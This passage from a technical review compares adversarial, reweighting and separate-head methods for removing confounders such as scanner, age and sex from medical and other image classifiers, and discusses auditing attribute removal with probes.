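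With ordinary training on all three datasets, a classifier could identify the scanner from the features 96 percent of the time. After adversarial training, it was right 34 percent of the time, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The average error in predicted age stayed about the same on UK Biobank, at 3.4 years compared with 3.2 under ordinary training, and fell slightly on the other two. Part of that improvement came from calculating the age error separately for each scanner, which Dinsdale and colleagues did so that UK Biobank's many scans wouldn't dominate the training. This equal weighting alone gave the same error on OASIS as the full method.

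They also trained on two collections at a time and tested on the third. The table gives the average error in years.

| Collection left out of training | Standard | Equal weighting | Equal weighting and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |
| OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Whitehall II | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |

The apparently large improvement on UK Biobank needs checking, because the error of 3.38 years and its standard deviation of 2.64 are identical to the figures for the network that was also trained on UK Biobank. If the figures are correct, training on 1,265 scans from other scanners gave the same error on UK Biobank as training on those scans plus 5,508 from UK Biobank itself. A copying error is also possible. In the other two cases, adversarial training made almost no difference once the weighting was equal.

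The task was also easier than diagnosing HIV, because people's ages were similar across the three collections, so removing information about the scanner removed little information about age. For collections with different age ranges, Dinsdale and colleagues propose training the scanner classifier only on people in the age range they share. CF-Net similarly trains its head on people for whom the confounder and the label are unrelated. *ImUnity* (2021) later used the same confusion loss in a network that converts scans from different sites to a common appearance.

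Removing information about the source doesn't always help. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, found that neither adversarial training nor three other methods significantly improved how well networks recognized scan types on unseen brain datasets. However, they corrected the features of already trained networks, whereas CF-Net and Dinsdale and colleagues changed the features during training.

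Deng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Genopathomic profiling identifies signatures for immunotherapy response of lung adenocarcinoma*, trained a network to predict from microscope slides of lung tumours whether a tumour had many mutations, which can indicate that immunotherapy will work. Slides are too large for a network to process whole, so the team cut them into small patches and gave every patch its patient's label. The network could then learn to recognise individual slides and memorise their labels. To discourage this, the team added an adversarial head, trained to identify which slide a patch came from, with a gradient reversal layer.

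For adenocarcinoma, the network's AUC was 0.853 on 100 held-out patients from the same database and 0.781 (95 percent confidence interval 0.610 to 0.952) on 111 patients from the Shanghai hospital. For a second type of lung cancer, it was close to guessing in Shanghai, at 0.524. Deng and colleagues report that the adversarial head improved performance, but they made that comparison only on the database that supplied the training slides, so the study doesn't show whether the head helped in Shanghai. The confounder is also unusual, because the network can't have memorised a new patient's slide. The adversarial head in this study addresses overfitting, so the results provide little evidence about confounders such as age that also vary among new patients.

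## Comparisons run by other research groups

Most of the evidence for BR-Net and MDN comes from the laboratory that developed them. Other groups have compared different adversarial methods with simpler methods that use the same attribute labels but leave the attribute in the features.

### Methods that leave the attribute in the features

Several of these methods sort the training images into groups, one for each combination of label and attribute. Let L_g be the average classification loss in group g, n_g the number of images in the group, n the total number of images and k the number of groups. Standard training minimises

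Σ_g (n_g / n) L_g

so a small group hardly counts. In the Waterbirds training set, only 56 of the 4,795 images show water birds on land, and they make up 1.2 percent of the loss.

*Resampling* draws the images so that every group appears equally often, which amounts to minimising

(1/k) Σ_g L_g

Balancing the four Waterbirds groups gives the 56 images in the smallest group a quarter of the total weight. Researchers can balance the groups by repeating images from the small ones (oversampling) or discarding images from the large ones (subsampling). Subsampling would leave only 224 images. With either method, the background no longer predicts the species, so the network gains little by using it.

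*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, trains on whichever group is doing worst. It minimises

max over g of L_g

by continually shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that this does little by itself, because a large network can memorise every training image. The loss is then close to zero in every group, and there is no worst group left to improve. On the CelebA photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the attribute was sex, Group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1 percent on the worst group. When training stopped early, before the network had memorised the images, Group DRO scored 88.3 percent and standard training 25.0.

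*Last-layer retraining* keeps the features of a standard network and replaces only its final layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). With the feature extractor fixed, they fitted new weights w on a small set containing equally many images from each group, minimising

(1/k) Σ_g L_g(w) + λ Σ_j |w_j|

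The last term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

The method works only if the standard network has learned the right features alongside the wrong ones. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the usual Waterbirds images and tested it on birds against plain grey backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 percent with the usual backgrounds to 93.7 percent, close to the 95.5 percent of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network could therefore recognise the birds well, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background. BR-Net and MDN try to remove the unwanted information from the features, which was unnecessary in this case.

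Retraining the last layer does not always work. In one test, each image had a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or truck, and the digit always indicated which one. The network relied so heavily on the digit that retraining the last layer could not fully recover the information about the vehicle. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network sometimes discards useful information before its last layer. They retrained the classifier on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

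*Domain-independent training*, which Wang and colleagues proposed, gives each attribute value its own classifying head on top of shared features. During training, an image updates only the head for its own attribute value. For a new image x, the network adds the heads' scores and chooses the label with the highest total:

ŷ = argmax over y of Σ_d s(y, d, x)

Here s(y, d, x) is the score that the head for attribute value d gives to label y for image x. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, with 95% of the cats in colour and 95% of the dogs in grey. The colour head is trained on 19 cats for every dog, which tends to raise its score for "cat" by log 19, or about 2.9, relative to "dog". The grey head has the opposite bias, and adding the two heads' scores cancels both biases. No colour label is needed for a new image.

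Resampling, Group DRO and last-layer retraining all need at least a few images in each group. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that methods such as Group DRO perform worse when 99.9 percent of the training images follow the bias. They used an image generator to create images of the missing combinations, such as blond men.

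### How much the standard network's tuning matters

The benefit of these methods depends heavily on how carefully researchers tune the standard network. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, trained each combination five times, and chose the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Three papers give these worst-group accuracies for the same two tasks:

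| Paper | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0% | 86.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 91.4% | 46.9% | 88.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 79.7% | 86.9% |

The first row compares a standard network trained to the end with Group DRO stopped early. Group DRO scores about the same in all three papers, but its lead shrinks from 26 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds and from 47 to 7 on CelebA, mostly because the standard network's scores rise.

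Subsampling did about as well as Group DRO on both image tasks, with worst-group accuracy of 89.1 percent on Waterbirds and 85.6 percent on CelebA, and an epoch took 5 minutes instead of 39. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They conclude that attribute labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Last-layer retraining reached 92.9 percent on Waterbirds and 88.3 percent on CelebA in its own paper, but the standard networks in that paper were among the weaker ones in the table.

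### Colour and grey pictures

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between adversarial training and these simpler methods. They used CIFAR-10S, a dataset of small images they built, with 5,000 training images per class. In the training set, five classes are 95 percent colour and the other five are 95 percent grey. The test set contains every image twice, once in colour and once in grey.

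They tested two adversarial methods. One used the uniform-confusion loss of Alvi and colleagues, and the other used gradient reversal with an extra projection step. They also trained a network to predict class and colour jointly, giving it 20 possible answers. To stop it from favouring common combinations, they divided each probability by that combination's share of the training set,

P_test(y, d | x) ∝ P_train(y, d | x) / P_train(y, d)

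and then added the results for the colour and grey versions of each class. For example, suppose a network gives a colour picture a probability of 0.8 for "colour cat" and 0.2 for "colour dog". If colour cats make up 9.5 percent of the training set and colour dogs 0.5 percent, division gives 8.4 for the cat and 40 for the dog, so the answer changes to "dog".

The table shows averages over five training runs. The bias score measures how unevenly the network's predictions of each class divide between the colour and grey copies. A score of 0 means an equal split.

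| Method | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5% | 0.074 |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 0.066 |
| Adversarial, uniform confusion | 83.8% | 0.101 |
| Adversarial, gradient reversal | 84.1% | 0.094 |
| Class and colour jointly, with correction | 90.3% | 0.040 |
| Separate heads, using only the matching one | 88.9% | 0.069 |
| Separate heads, adding the scores | 92.0% | 0.004 |

Both adversarial methods lost more than four points of accuracy, well beyond the variation between runs, and their predictions depended more on colour than the standard network's did. Separate heads did best, but only when the network added their scores.

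The methods ranked similarly when Wang and colleagues replaced the grey pictures with ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The standard network scored 79.4 percent, the adversarial methods 74.1 and 73.1, and separate heads 83.5. Oversampling fell slightly below standard training, to 78.6 percent, because the network memorised the few pictures it saw repeatedly.

Separate heads work less well when data are scarce. In *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021) kept only 5 percent of the CIFAR-10S training pictures, which left 12 or 13 exceptions in each class. Many medical datasets are even smaller. On colour test pictures, the standard network scored 41.0 percent, separate heads 59.3, and a network trained on the same pictures in grey 65.6. Separate heads therefore trailed the grey-trained network by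 6.3 points, compared with 0.6 on the full dataset. Predicting class and colour jointly scored 41.5 percent, hardly better than standard training.

### Why the adversarial methods lost accuracy

Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial training blurs the boundaries between classes as well as the boundary between colour and grey. Their feature plots show the classes overlapping. They also trained a network only on colour pictures, where colour could not serve as a shortcut, and found that a simple classifier could still use the network's features to tell colour from grey 82 percent of the time. The features therefore contain information about colour even without bias, and they argue that removing it damages the features.

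That argument is incomplete, because their own results show that a network can recognise these objects without colour. Their network trained only on grey pictures scored 93.0 percent on colour ones, more than any method in the table. The problem seems to be the adversarial methods' objective.

In the CIFAR-10S training set, 95 percent of colour pictures and 5 percent of grey ones belong to the five mostly colour classes. If a network's predictions are independent of colour, then by Zhao and Gordon's theorem its error rates on colour and grey pictures must add up to at least 90 percentage points. Half the pictures are in colour, so such a network's accuracy on the training set can't exceed 55 percent. A network that turned every picture grey before classifying it would still make predictions that depend on colour, because its predictions would indicate the class, and the class usually indicates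 the colour.

Full independence is therefore the wrong target for CIFAR-10S. Independence within each class would not have penalised a network that ignored colour, but Wang and colleagues did not test an adversary that enforces this. The adversaries they tested also fell well short of full independence, since a new classifier could still recognise colour from the features 78.2 percent of the time, down from 99.0 percent.

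The tuning may have hurt the adversarial methods too. Wang and colleagues chose the settings on 10,000 held-out training pictures, which presumably had the same bias as the rest, so using colour would have raised the score. They also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, for the adversarial networks than for the standard one.

### The CelebA results

Wang and colleagues' second experiment addresses some of these objections. They trained networks to recognise 39 attributes in CelebA photographs, such as smiling or being bald, with gender as the attribute to ignore. On average, 80 percent of the people with a given attribute were of the same gender. They scored the networks by mean average precision over 34 of these attributes, weighted as if each were equally common among men and women.

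| Method | Mean average precision | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.7% | 0.010 |
| Adversarial, uniform confusion | 71.9% | 0.019 |
| Class and gender jointly | 73.8% | 0.007 |
| Separate heads, adding the scores | 76.3% | −0.035 |
| Oversampling | 77.6% | −0.061 |

Bias amplification is positive if an attribute is more strongly linked to gender in the network's predictions than in the data, and negative if it is less strongly linked.

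This time, Wang and colleagues tried many weights for the adversarial loss and many training lengths for the adversary, and chose the model by its gender-balanced score. They considered only models whose features had become less informative about gender, since the others were practically the same as the standard network. Adversarial training still lost 2.8 points. The paper gives no margins of error for CelebA, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

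Oversampling did best on CelebA, although Wang and colleagues mainly recommend separate heads. They attribute oversampling's result to the dataset's size and milder imbalance, which make memorisation less of a problem. Separate heads helped most where the imbalance was greatest. They improved the score on 24 of the 34 attributes, including every one for which more than 80 percent of the examples came from one gender. With less imbalance, the drawback of training each head on fewer examples could outweigh the benefit.

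### Medical images and tuned baselines

*MEDFAIR* (2022) extended these comparisons to medicine, testing eleven methods on ten datasets. Three of the methods were adversarial: LAFTR, which trains a network to predict a protected attribute from the features; CFair, which aligns the features of different groups within each label; and Kim and colleagues' mutual-information method, which the BR-Net paper had compared with its own method on faces. No method was significantly better than standard training.

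*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* presents NH-Fair, a benchmark that is newer than *MEDFAIR* and tuned its methods more thoroughly. It compared thirteen methods with standard training on seven image datasets, trying 100 to 200 combinations of settings, including the optimiser, for each method and dataset. The project took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The best optimiser differed between datasets, so a comparison that uses one optimiser throughout can favour some methods by accident.

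The researchers chose the standard network first. If a₁ and a₂ are its accuracies on two groups, and u₁ and u₂ are the best accuracies that any standard network reached on each, they chose the network with the smallest distance

√((u₁ − a₁)² + (u₂ − a₂)²)

They then applied a rule they call *fairness without harm* to the other methods. Suppose the standard network scores 90 percent on one group and 80 percent on the other. A method that scores 91 and 83 is "optimal" because both scores rise. One that scores 88 and 83 is "sub-optimal" because it narrows the gap but lowers the first group's score. If both scores fall, the result is "degradation", and 92 and 78 would be "unwanted" because the lower score falls further. For each method, the researchers chose a model from the best category it reached on the validation data and then tested it on new images.

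LAFTR was the only method in which a second network is trained to predict the attribute. The table compares it with standard training. The score is accuracy, or AUC for the two medical datasets. The gap is the difference between the groups' scores, and an equalised-odds score of 100 means the network recognises each class equally well in both groups.

| Dataset (label, attribute) | Score: standard, LAFTR | Gap: standard, LAFTR | Equalised odds: standard, LAFTR |
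|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (wavy hair, gender) | 86.57, 86.55 | 6.76, 6.93 | 81.91, 81.15 |
| UTKFace (gender, race) | 92.75, 93.17 | 2.26, 2.61 | 97.62, 97.44 |
| FairFace (ethnicity, gender) | 66.76, 66.44 | 0.87, 1.76 | 96.22, 94.73 |
| Facet (visible face, gender) | 67.55, 70.74 | 4.31, 2.82 | 96.47, 96.38 |
| HAM10000 (malignant lesion, age) | 88.35, 86.71 | 4.11, 6.18 | 86.79, 93.28 |
| Fitz17k (malignant lesion, skin type) | 89.74, 90.95 | 2.92, 2.87 | 94.92, 93.68 |
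| Waterbirds (species, background) | 85.63, 85.72 | 2.87, 3.56 | 66.53, 68.22 |

On the test images, LAFTR was optimal on three datasets, sub-optimal on none, degrading on one and unwanted on three. It did not lose accuracy the way Wang and colleagues' adversaries did, but it widened the gap on five of the seven datasets. On HAM10000, the skin-lesion photographs on which the R-MDN paper tested BR-Net, LAFTR lowered the AUC and widened the gap but improved equalised odds.

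Many of these differences are small. LAFTR fell into the same category on the validation and test images for only three of the seven datasets. The paper concludes that most of the specialised methods do not reliably beat well-tuned standard training.

Its most successful method, RandAugment, doesn't use attribute labels. It randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training images, and it was optimal on all seven datasets. But a method can count as optimal when both groups improve, even if the gap between them grows. The gap was larger with RandAugment than with the standard network on five of the datasets, so the result is better evidence that varied training images improve performance than that they reduce bias.

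Comparing accuracy across whole groups can also hide a shortcut. In the invented cohort, the classifier that used age was right for 80 percent of people over fifty and 77 percent of people under fifty, but it detected 90 percent of the older patients and only 50 percent of the younger ones. Similarly, on Waterbirds, the standard network's accuracy differed by only 2.9 points between backgrounds, but its equalised-odds score of 66.5 shows that the background strongly affected how well it recognised each species.

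By that measure, two of the methods that leave the attribute in the features, resampling (90.9) and last-layer retraining (97.8), did much better than LAFTR (68.2). Group DRO scored about the same as LAFTR, at 67.3, and separate heads did worst, at 47.3. NH-Fair's version of separate heads needs the attribute of each new image, which suggests that it used only the head matching that attribute. If so, each head would have kept its bias toward the species most common in its training images. Adding the heads' scores would have cancelled that bias.

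The paper warns against relying on Waterbirds, because many methods improve both accuracy and fairness on it but few do so on photographs of people. The warning is fair for social disparities, whose causes are often less clear than a mismatched background. For confounding, though, Waterbirds is the most relevant of the seven datasets because it was built around a known shortcut.

### Choosing the wrong groups

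A method can also fail because researchers give it the wrong attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiments on a real problem with chest X-rays. A diagnostic network was less accurate for one sex, but balancing the numbers of men and women did not help. Researchers later traced the disparity to chest drains and the wires of heart monitors. The network had used these as signs of disease, and they were not equally common in men and women.

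Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets, three of images and one of online comments. In the X-ray version, the label was fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker, and the second attribute was the patient's sex. The shortcut matched the label in 95 percent of the training images for one sex and 80 percent for the other. In the test images, label, pacemaker and sex were unrelated. They tested Group DRO, resampling, separate heads and CFair with up to 15 ways of dividing the training data.

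Grouping by shortcut and label together improved the AUC by more than 0.07 in some cases. Grouping by the second attribute, such as sex, performed worse than standard training in 10 of 16 experiments, even though the standard network's accuracy differed visibly between those groups.

The training set already had equally many men and women, and half of each had the disease, so balancing the data by sex changed nothing and the pacemaker still predicted the disease. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and disease removed that link. Alloula and colleagues measured how far each reweighted training set was from the unbiased test set, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The divergence was 0.527 both without reweighting and after balancing by sex. It fell to 0.113 after balancing by pacemaker and disease, and to zero after balancing all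 eight combinations of sex, pacemaker and disease.

These divergences predicted the results for Group DRO and resampling, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. They even predicted the disparities for the second attribute. The table gives averages for the two methods.

| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy of the two second-attribute groups | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
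| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Second attribute, shortcut and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The best way to reduce a disparity between men and women may be to correct for an attribute other than sex. Mistakes in the group labels did less harm than choosing the wrong attribute. Group DRO and resampling still beat standard training when up to half of the labels were wrong.

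Alloula and colleagues suggest that poor choices of groups partly explain why *MEDFAIR* and other benchmarks found so little benefit. This is plausible for benchmarks that divide people by sex, age or skin type when no one knows why the network treats those groups differently. But Alloula and colleagues knew the cause of the bias because they had built it into the data, and researchers with a real dataset rarely know the cause. The study also used nearly the same training settings for every method, so its results don't show how each would perform after careful tuning.

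### What the comparisons imply for BR-Net and MDN

None of these comparisons included BR-Net or MDN. Wang and colleagues tested uniform confusion and gradient reversal; *MEDFAIR* tested LAFTR, CFair and the method of Kim and colleagues; NH-Fair tested LAFTR; and Alloula and colleagues tested CFair.

The results on CIFAR-10S apply most directly to BR-Net when its adversarial head trains on images of every class. Colour has only two values, so BR-Net's target of mean independence is the same as full independence, and the 55 percent limit on training accuracy applies to it too. Its squared-correlation loss might make training more stable, but it can't remove that limit. None of the comparisons tests BR-Net on continuous attributes, and its ability to handle them is its main advantage. NH-Fair, for instance, divides patients into those above and below sixty instead of using their ages.

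Defenders of adversarial training can argue that an untuned adversary is not a fair test, since Kim and colleagues stated from the start that the adversarial head must be close to optimal. This objection is partly reasonable for CIFAR-10S, where the tuning images were probably biased, but weaker for CelebA and NH-Fair, where the researchers searched extensively for good settings. However, the NH-Fair researchers tried only adversarial weights between 0.1 and 1 and chose models by each group's overall score, which can miss a model's reliance on a shortcut.

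The case for conditional training is stronger. The proof by Reimers and colleagues and CF-Net's results on adolescents suggest that full independence from the attribute reduces accuracy when the attribute and label are associated in the training data. Dinsdale and colleagues' adversary reduced accuracy only slightly, and scanner and age were only weakly associated in their data. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence against CF-Net.

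Conditional training hasn't clearly succeeded in other groups' experiments either. CFair, a conditional method, was among those that failed to beat standard training in *MEDFAIR*. It lost up to 0.14 in AUC when Alloula and colleagues gave it the wrong attribute. CFair aligns features within every label, whereas CF-Net trains its head on a single chosen class.

MDN has no adversary and includes the label in its regression, so the failures of adversarial training are weak evidence about how well it works. The findings on tuning are more relevant, because MDN's lead over the standard network on the face photographs was only 1.7 points, while two papers' standard networks differed by 25 points on Waterbirds. MDN also receives the attribute of every test image, which most of the methods in these comparisons do not. A fair test would compare MDN with a well-tuned standard network that has a separate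 decision threshold for each group, and with a network that adds the scores of its separate heads.

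## Testing whether the attribute can still be recovered

Adversarial methods are meant to remove an attribute from the features, but most of the comparisons so far evaluate only the classifier's predictions. A more direct test is to check whether a separate classifier, called a *probe*, can predict the attribute from the features once training has finished.

### How the audit works

1. Freeze the feature extractor and compute the features of every image.
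2. Divide the people into a training part and a test part, keeping all of one person's images together.
3. Train a new classifier, starting from random weights, to predict the attribute from the features in the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare the result with chance, and with a probe trained in the same way on a standard network's features.

If the attribute has two equally common values, chance accuracy is 50 percent. In other cases, the auditor can shuffle the attribute labels, retrain the probe and use its new score as the chance level.

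When the label is correlated with the attribute, a probe can score well by recognising the label alone. In the CIFAR-10S training set, a probe that recognised only the object would be right 95 percent of the time about whether a picture was in colour. The auditor therefore has to balance the attribute within each label or use examples with a single label.

A probe can also score above chance on features from a network that was never trained on the task. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, trained probes to predict patients' race from chest X-rays. The AUC, which varied by racial group, was 0.78 to 0.80 on features from a network trained to detect disease, 0.77 to 0.79 on those from a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 on those from a network with random weights.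 A score of 0.78 on the disease-detection network is therefore no evidence that its training taught it to recognise race.

### Why the adversarial head cannot audit its own work

An adversarial head may score at chance during training because it adapted too slowly to changes in the extractor, so the features may still contain the attribute. A new probe avoids this problem because the features stay fixed while it learns.

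Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, compared the accuracy of an adversarial head with that of a new probe trained afterward. They trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative, using gradient reversal against a head that predicted the tweet author's race. An earlier project had inferred the race labels from location and wording. After 50 passes through the data, the head's accuracy was 49.0 percent. A new probe of the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets as the head, reached 56.0 percent. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, probe accuracy was 59.7 percent.

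They found the same pattern with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The table gives the probe's accuracy, where chance is 50 percent.

| Task and attribute | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some but not all of the information in every case. Larger heads and larger adversarial weights helped only in some cases. Training against five heads at once lowered the first result to 54.8 percent, but with ten heads the network could not learn the main task.

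*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, questioned part of this evidence. It tested the gender and age probes on text from other sources, and most did little better than chance. For gender, accuracy after adversarial training was 52.6 percent on tweets by 100 other authors and 50.7 percent on another Twitter collection. The probes for the standard network transferred just as badly, so they too had probably learned peculiarities of one sample. The follow-up did not retest race. Its results show that an audit should include data from another source, but they don't make the training head a reliable check, because a new probe could find links in the same data that the head had missed.

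### Audits of adversarially trained networks

The most favourable result for adversarial training comes from the HIV study. Zhao and colleagues retrained CF-Net's age predictor from scratch on the frozen features of the controls in the training folds, then tested it on the controls in the held-out fold. The correlation between predicted and true age was 0.12 with CF-Net's features (about 1 percent of the variance in age) and 0.95 with the standard network's (90 percent). The result for the standard network also shows that the predictor could learn age from so few people.

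The paper gives a p-value of 0.17 for the correlation of 0.12. With all 223 controls, the p-value would be about 0.07, so the test may have used fewer people. More importantly, the probe had the same two-layer design as the adversarial head and the same target, age in years, so it could miss relations too complex for that design. It was also not designed to detect features that separate middle-aged people from both the young and the old, and such features are allowed under mean independence. The audit covered only controls, so it gives no information about age in the patients' features.

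Adversarial training was less successful at removing colour. As a check that the training had worked, Wang and colleagues report that their probe's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 78.2 percent. Chance was 50 percent, however, so the probe still had more than half of its original advantage over guessing.

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, tested a network with BR-Net's architecture but with cross-entropy instead of squared correlation as the adversarial loss. The network predicted a mouse's age from gene activity in its tissue, while an adversarial head tried to identify the mouse's sex, the tissue, the measuring platform and the dataset. They updated the head five times per training step to keep it strong. A simple logistic regression still recovered all four attributes more accurately than a shuffled-label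 baseline. Its accuracy mostly fell as the adversarial weight rose, though not steadily. The result adds to the doubts about adversarial removal in general, but it doesn't test BR-Net's own loss or its use on images.

A probe can recover the attribute even when it is simpler than the head used in adversarial training. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a language model summarised health records while being trained against a two-layer head that predicted the patient's recorded gender. Logistic regression still recovered gender with 70.0 percent accuracy, down from 76.9 percent.

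A simple probe's failure is weak evidence that an attribute has been removed, because a nonlinear probe may still recover it. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) applied LEACE to the features of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray network. Afterwards, a linear probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.683, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.994. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports a similar gap for a nonlinear version of LEACE, with linear probes near chance and nonlinear probes at an AUC of 0.83 to 0.91. In that study, training against several adversarial heads worked better, reducing the probe's AUC from 0.96 to between 0.52 and 0.77, depending on the settings. It also lowered diagnostic AUC by one to three points.

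Probes that pool images across all labels can also miss information. He et al. applied LEACE to chest X-ray features and tried to recover whether a patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. They could not recover this across the whole population, but they could among patients with the same diagnosis.

### How probes mislead in both directions

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that neither a high nor a low probe score reliably shows whether a representation still encodes the attribute.

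A test can score high at predicting the attribute even after the attribute has been completely removed, because features that contain only the label may still predict it, as they would in CIFAR-10S. Testing only on images that share the same label, as Zhao and colleagues did, prevents this.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that a probe may rely on the label's features even when this brings no gain in accuracy. For example, take four images with one feature for the attribute and one for the task:

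| Attribute | Attribute feature | Task feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Yes | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| No | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The attribute feature alone separates the two groups perfectly, and the nearest image lies a distance of 1 from the boundary. Many classifiers learn the boundary that maximizes this distance, called the *margin*. Here that boundary gives both features equal weight, which increases the margin to 2/√2, or about 1.41. A method that removes whatever the probe uses would therefore also damage the task feature.

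Probe accuracy can also be low when removal has failed. Kumar and colleagues prove that two sets of features can give the same probe accuracy even though only one still contains the attribute. Training may even favor the set that contains it, because the attribute helps separate the labels by a wider margin. The proof assumes that the original features are fixed and that the adversary acts on an added linear layer, whereas CF-Net trains the whole feature extractor.

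Their experiments on text don't rely on these assumptions. In one, a network predicted whether one sentence contradicted another, and the unwanted attribute was the presence of words such as "nobody" or "never". After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy levelled off near what could be achieved from the label alone, as it would if the attribute had been completely removed. But the classifier did worse than it should have on sentences where negation and contradiction didn't occur together.

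To measure this, they define a *spuriousness score*,

ψ = |1 − A / A*|

where A is the classifier's accuracy on examples that go against the usual link between label and attribute, and A* is the accuracy on the same examples of a classifier that doesn't use the attribute. In the invented cohort, these examples are the 40 younger patients and 20 older controls. The classifier that used age was right for 30 of these 60 people and the other for 45, so the score is 1 − 0.50/0.75, or 0.33. Estimating A* requires a separate classifier, which Kumar and colleagues trained on examples with only one attribute value.

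They also started adversarial training from a classifier that made almost no use of the attribute, and its spuriousness score rose. They recommend this test as a basic check, since a removal method shouldn't make a classifier rely on the attribute it is meant to remove.

### Presence, use and unequal errors

A probe tests whether the attribute is present in the features, but not whether the classifier uses it or makes more errors in one group than another.

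Suppose a network computes two features from a chest X-ray, one for a shadow on the lung and one for the patient's sex. The classification head diagnoses disease whenever there is a shadow and gives the sex feature zero weight. In both sexes, the shadow appears in 90 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people. A probe can recover sex every time, but changing the sex feature never changes a diagnosis, and the error rates are the same for men and women.

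If the shadow appears in only 70 percent of ill women, the classifier misses more women than men, although it still doesn't use the sex feature. Removing sex from the features would not correct this.

Glocker and colleagues therefore describe a positive probe result as necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses the attribute. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made colour harder to recover, yet the network's predictions depended more on colour than before. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that a probe could recover the attribute about equally well from networks trained on biased and on balanced data, although the network trained on balanced data had much higher worst-group accuracy.

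Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, adapted adversarial training to test whether a classifier uses an attribute. They trained 125 networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, each with an additional head that predicted age. They used the head's gradients to push the feature extractor towards encoding age in some networks and away from it in others. They then used a probe to measure how much age information each network contained. If networks with more age information also have more uneven error rates across ages, the classifier is probably using age as a shortcut.

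This correlation was 0.22 on the original data and not significant on balanced data. It rose to 0.67 when Brown and colleagues selected the training images so that patients with fluid were 11 years older on average than those without. The amount of age information in a network, on its own, poorly predicted how much its performance varied with age. Among networks from which a probe could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6 percent per decade of age after balanced training and 47 percent after biased training.

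Brown and colleagues also tested a network that diagnosed skin conditions. It was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients, but this gap was not significantly related to how much age information the network contained, so they conclude that a shortcut was not the cause. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.07), not far below the 0.22 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

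### Probes, distance correlation and saliency maps

dcor² doesn't require training a classifier, but it compares distances across all the features together, so a few informative ones may hardly affect it. Suppose one feature in 100 records a two-valued attribute exactly and the other 99 are unrelated noise with the same spread. A probe can recover the attribute perfectly, but dcor² is only about 0.1.

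The HIV results fit this pattern. The standard network's features had a distance correlation of only 0.21 with age, but the probe's predictions from those features had a correlation of 0.95 with age. Without the probe, CF-Net's distance correlation of 0.07 would therefore be weak evidence that age had been removed. dcor² is still useful alongside the probe because it can detect links that a probe for average age would miss.

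*Saliency maps* mark the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, so they tell us more about whether the network uses an attribute than about whether its features still contain it. They work best when a shortcut occupies its own part of the image, as a pacemaker does. Ageing and HIV can affect the same tissue, and a bright area on the map doesn't show which of them the network is responding to.

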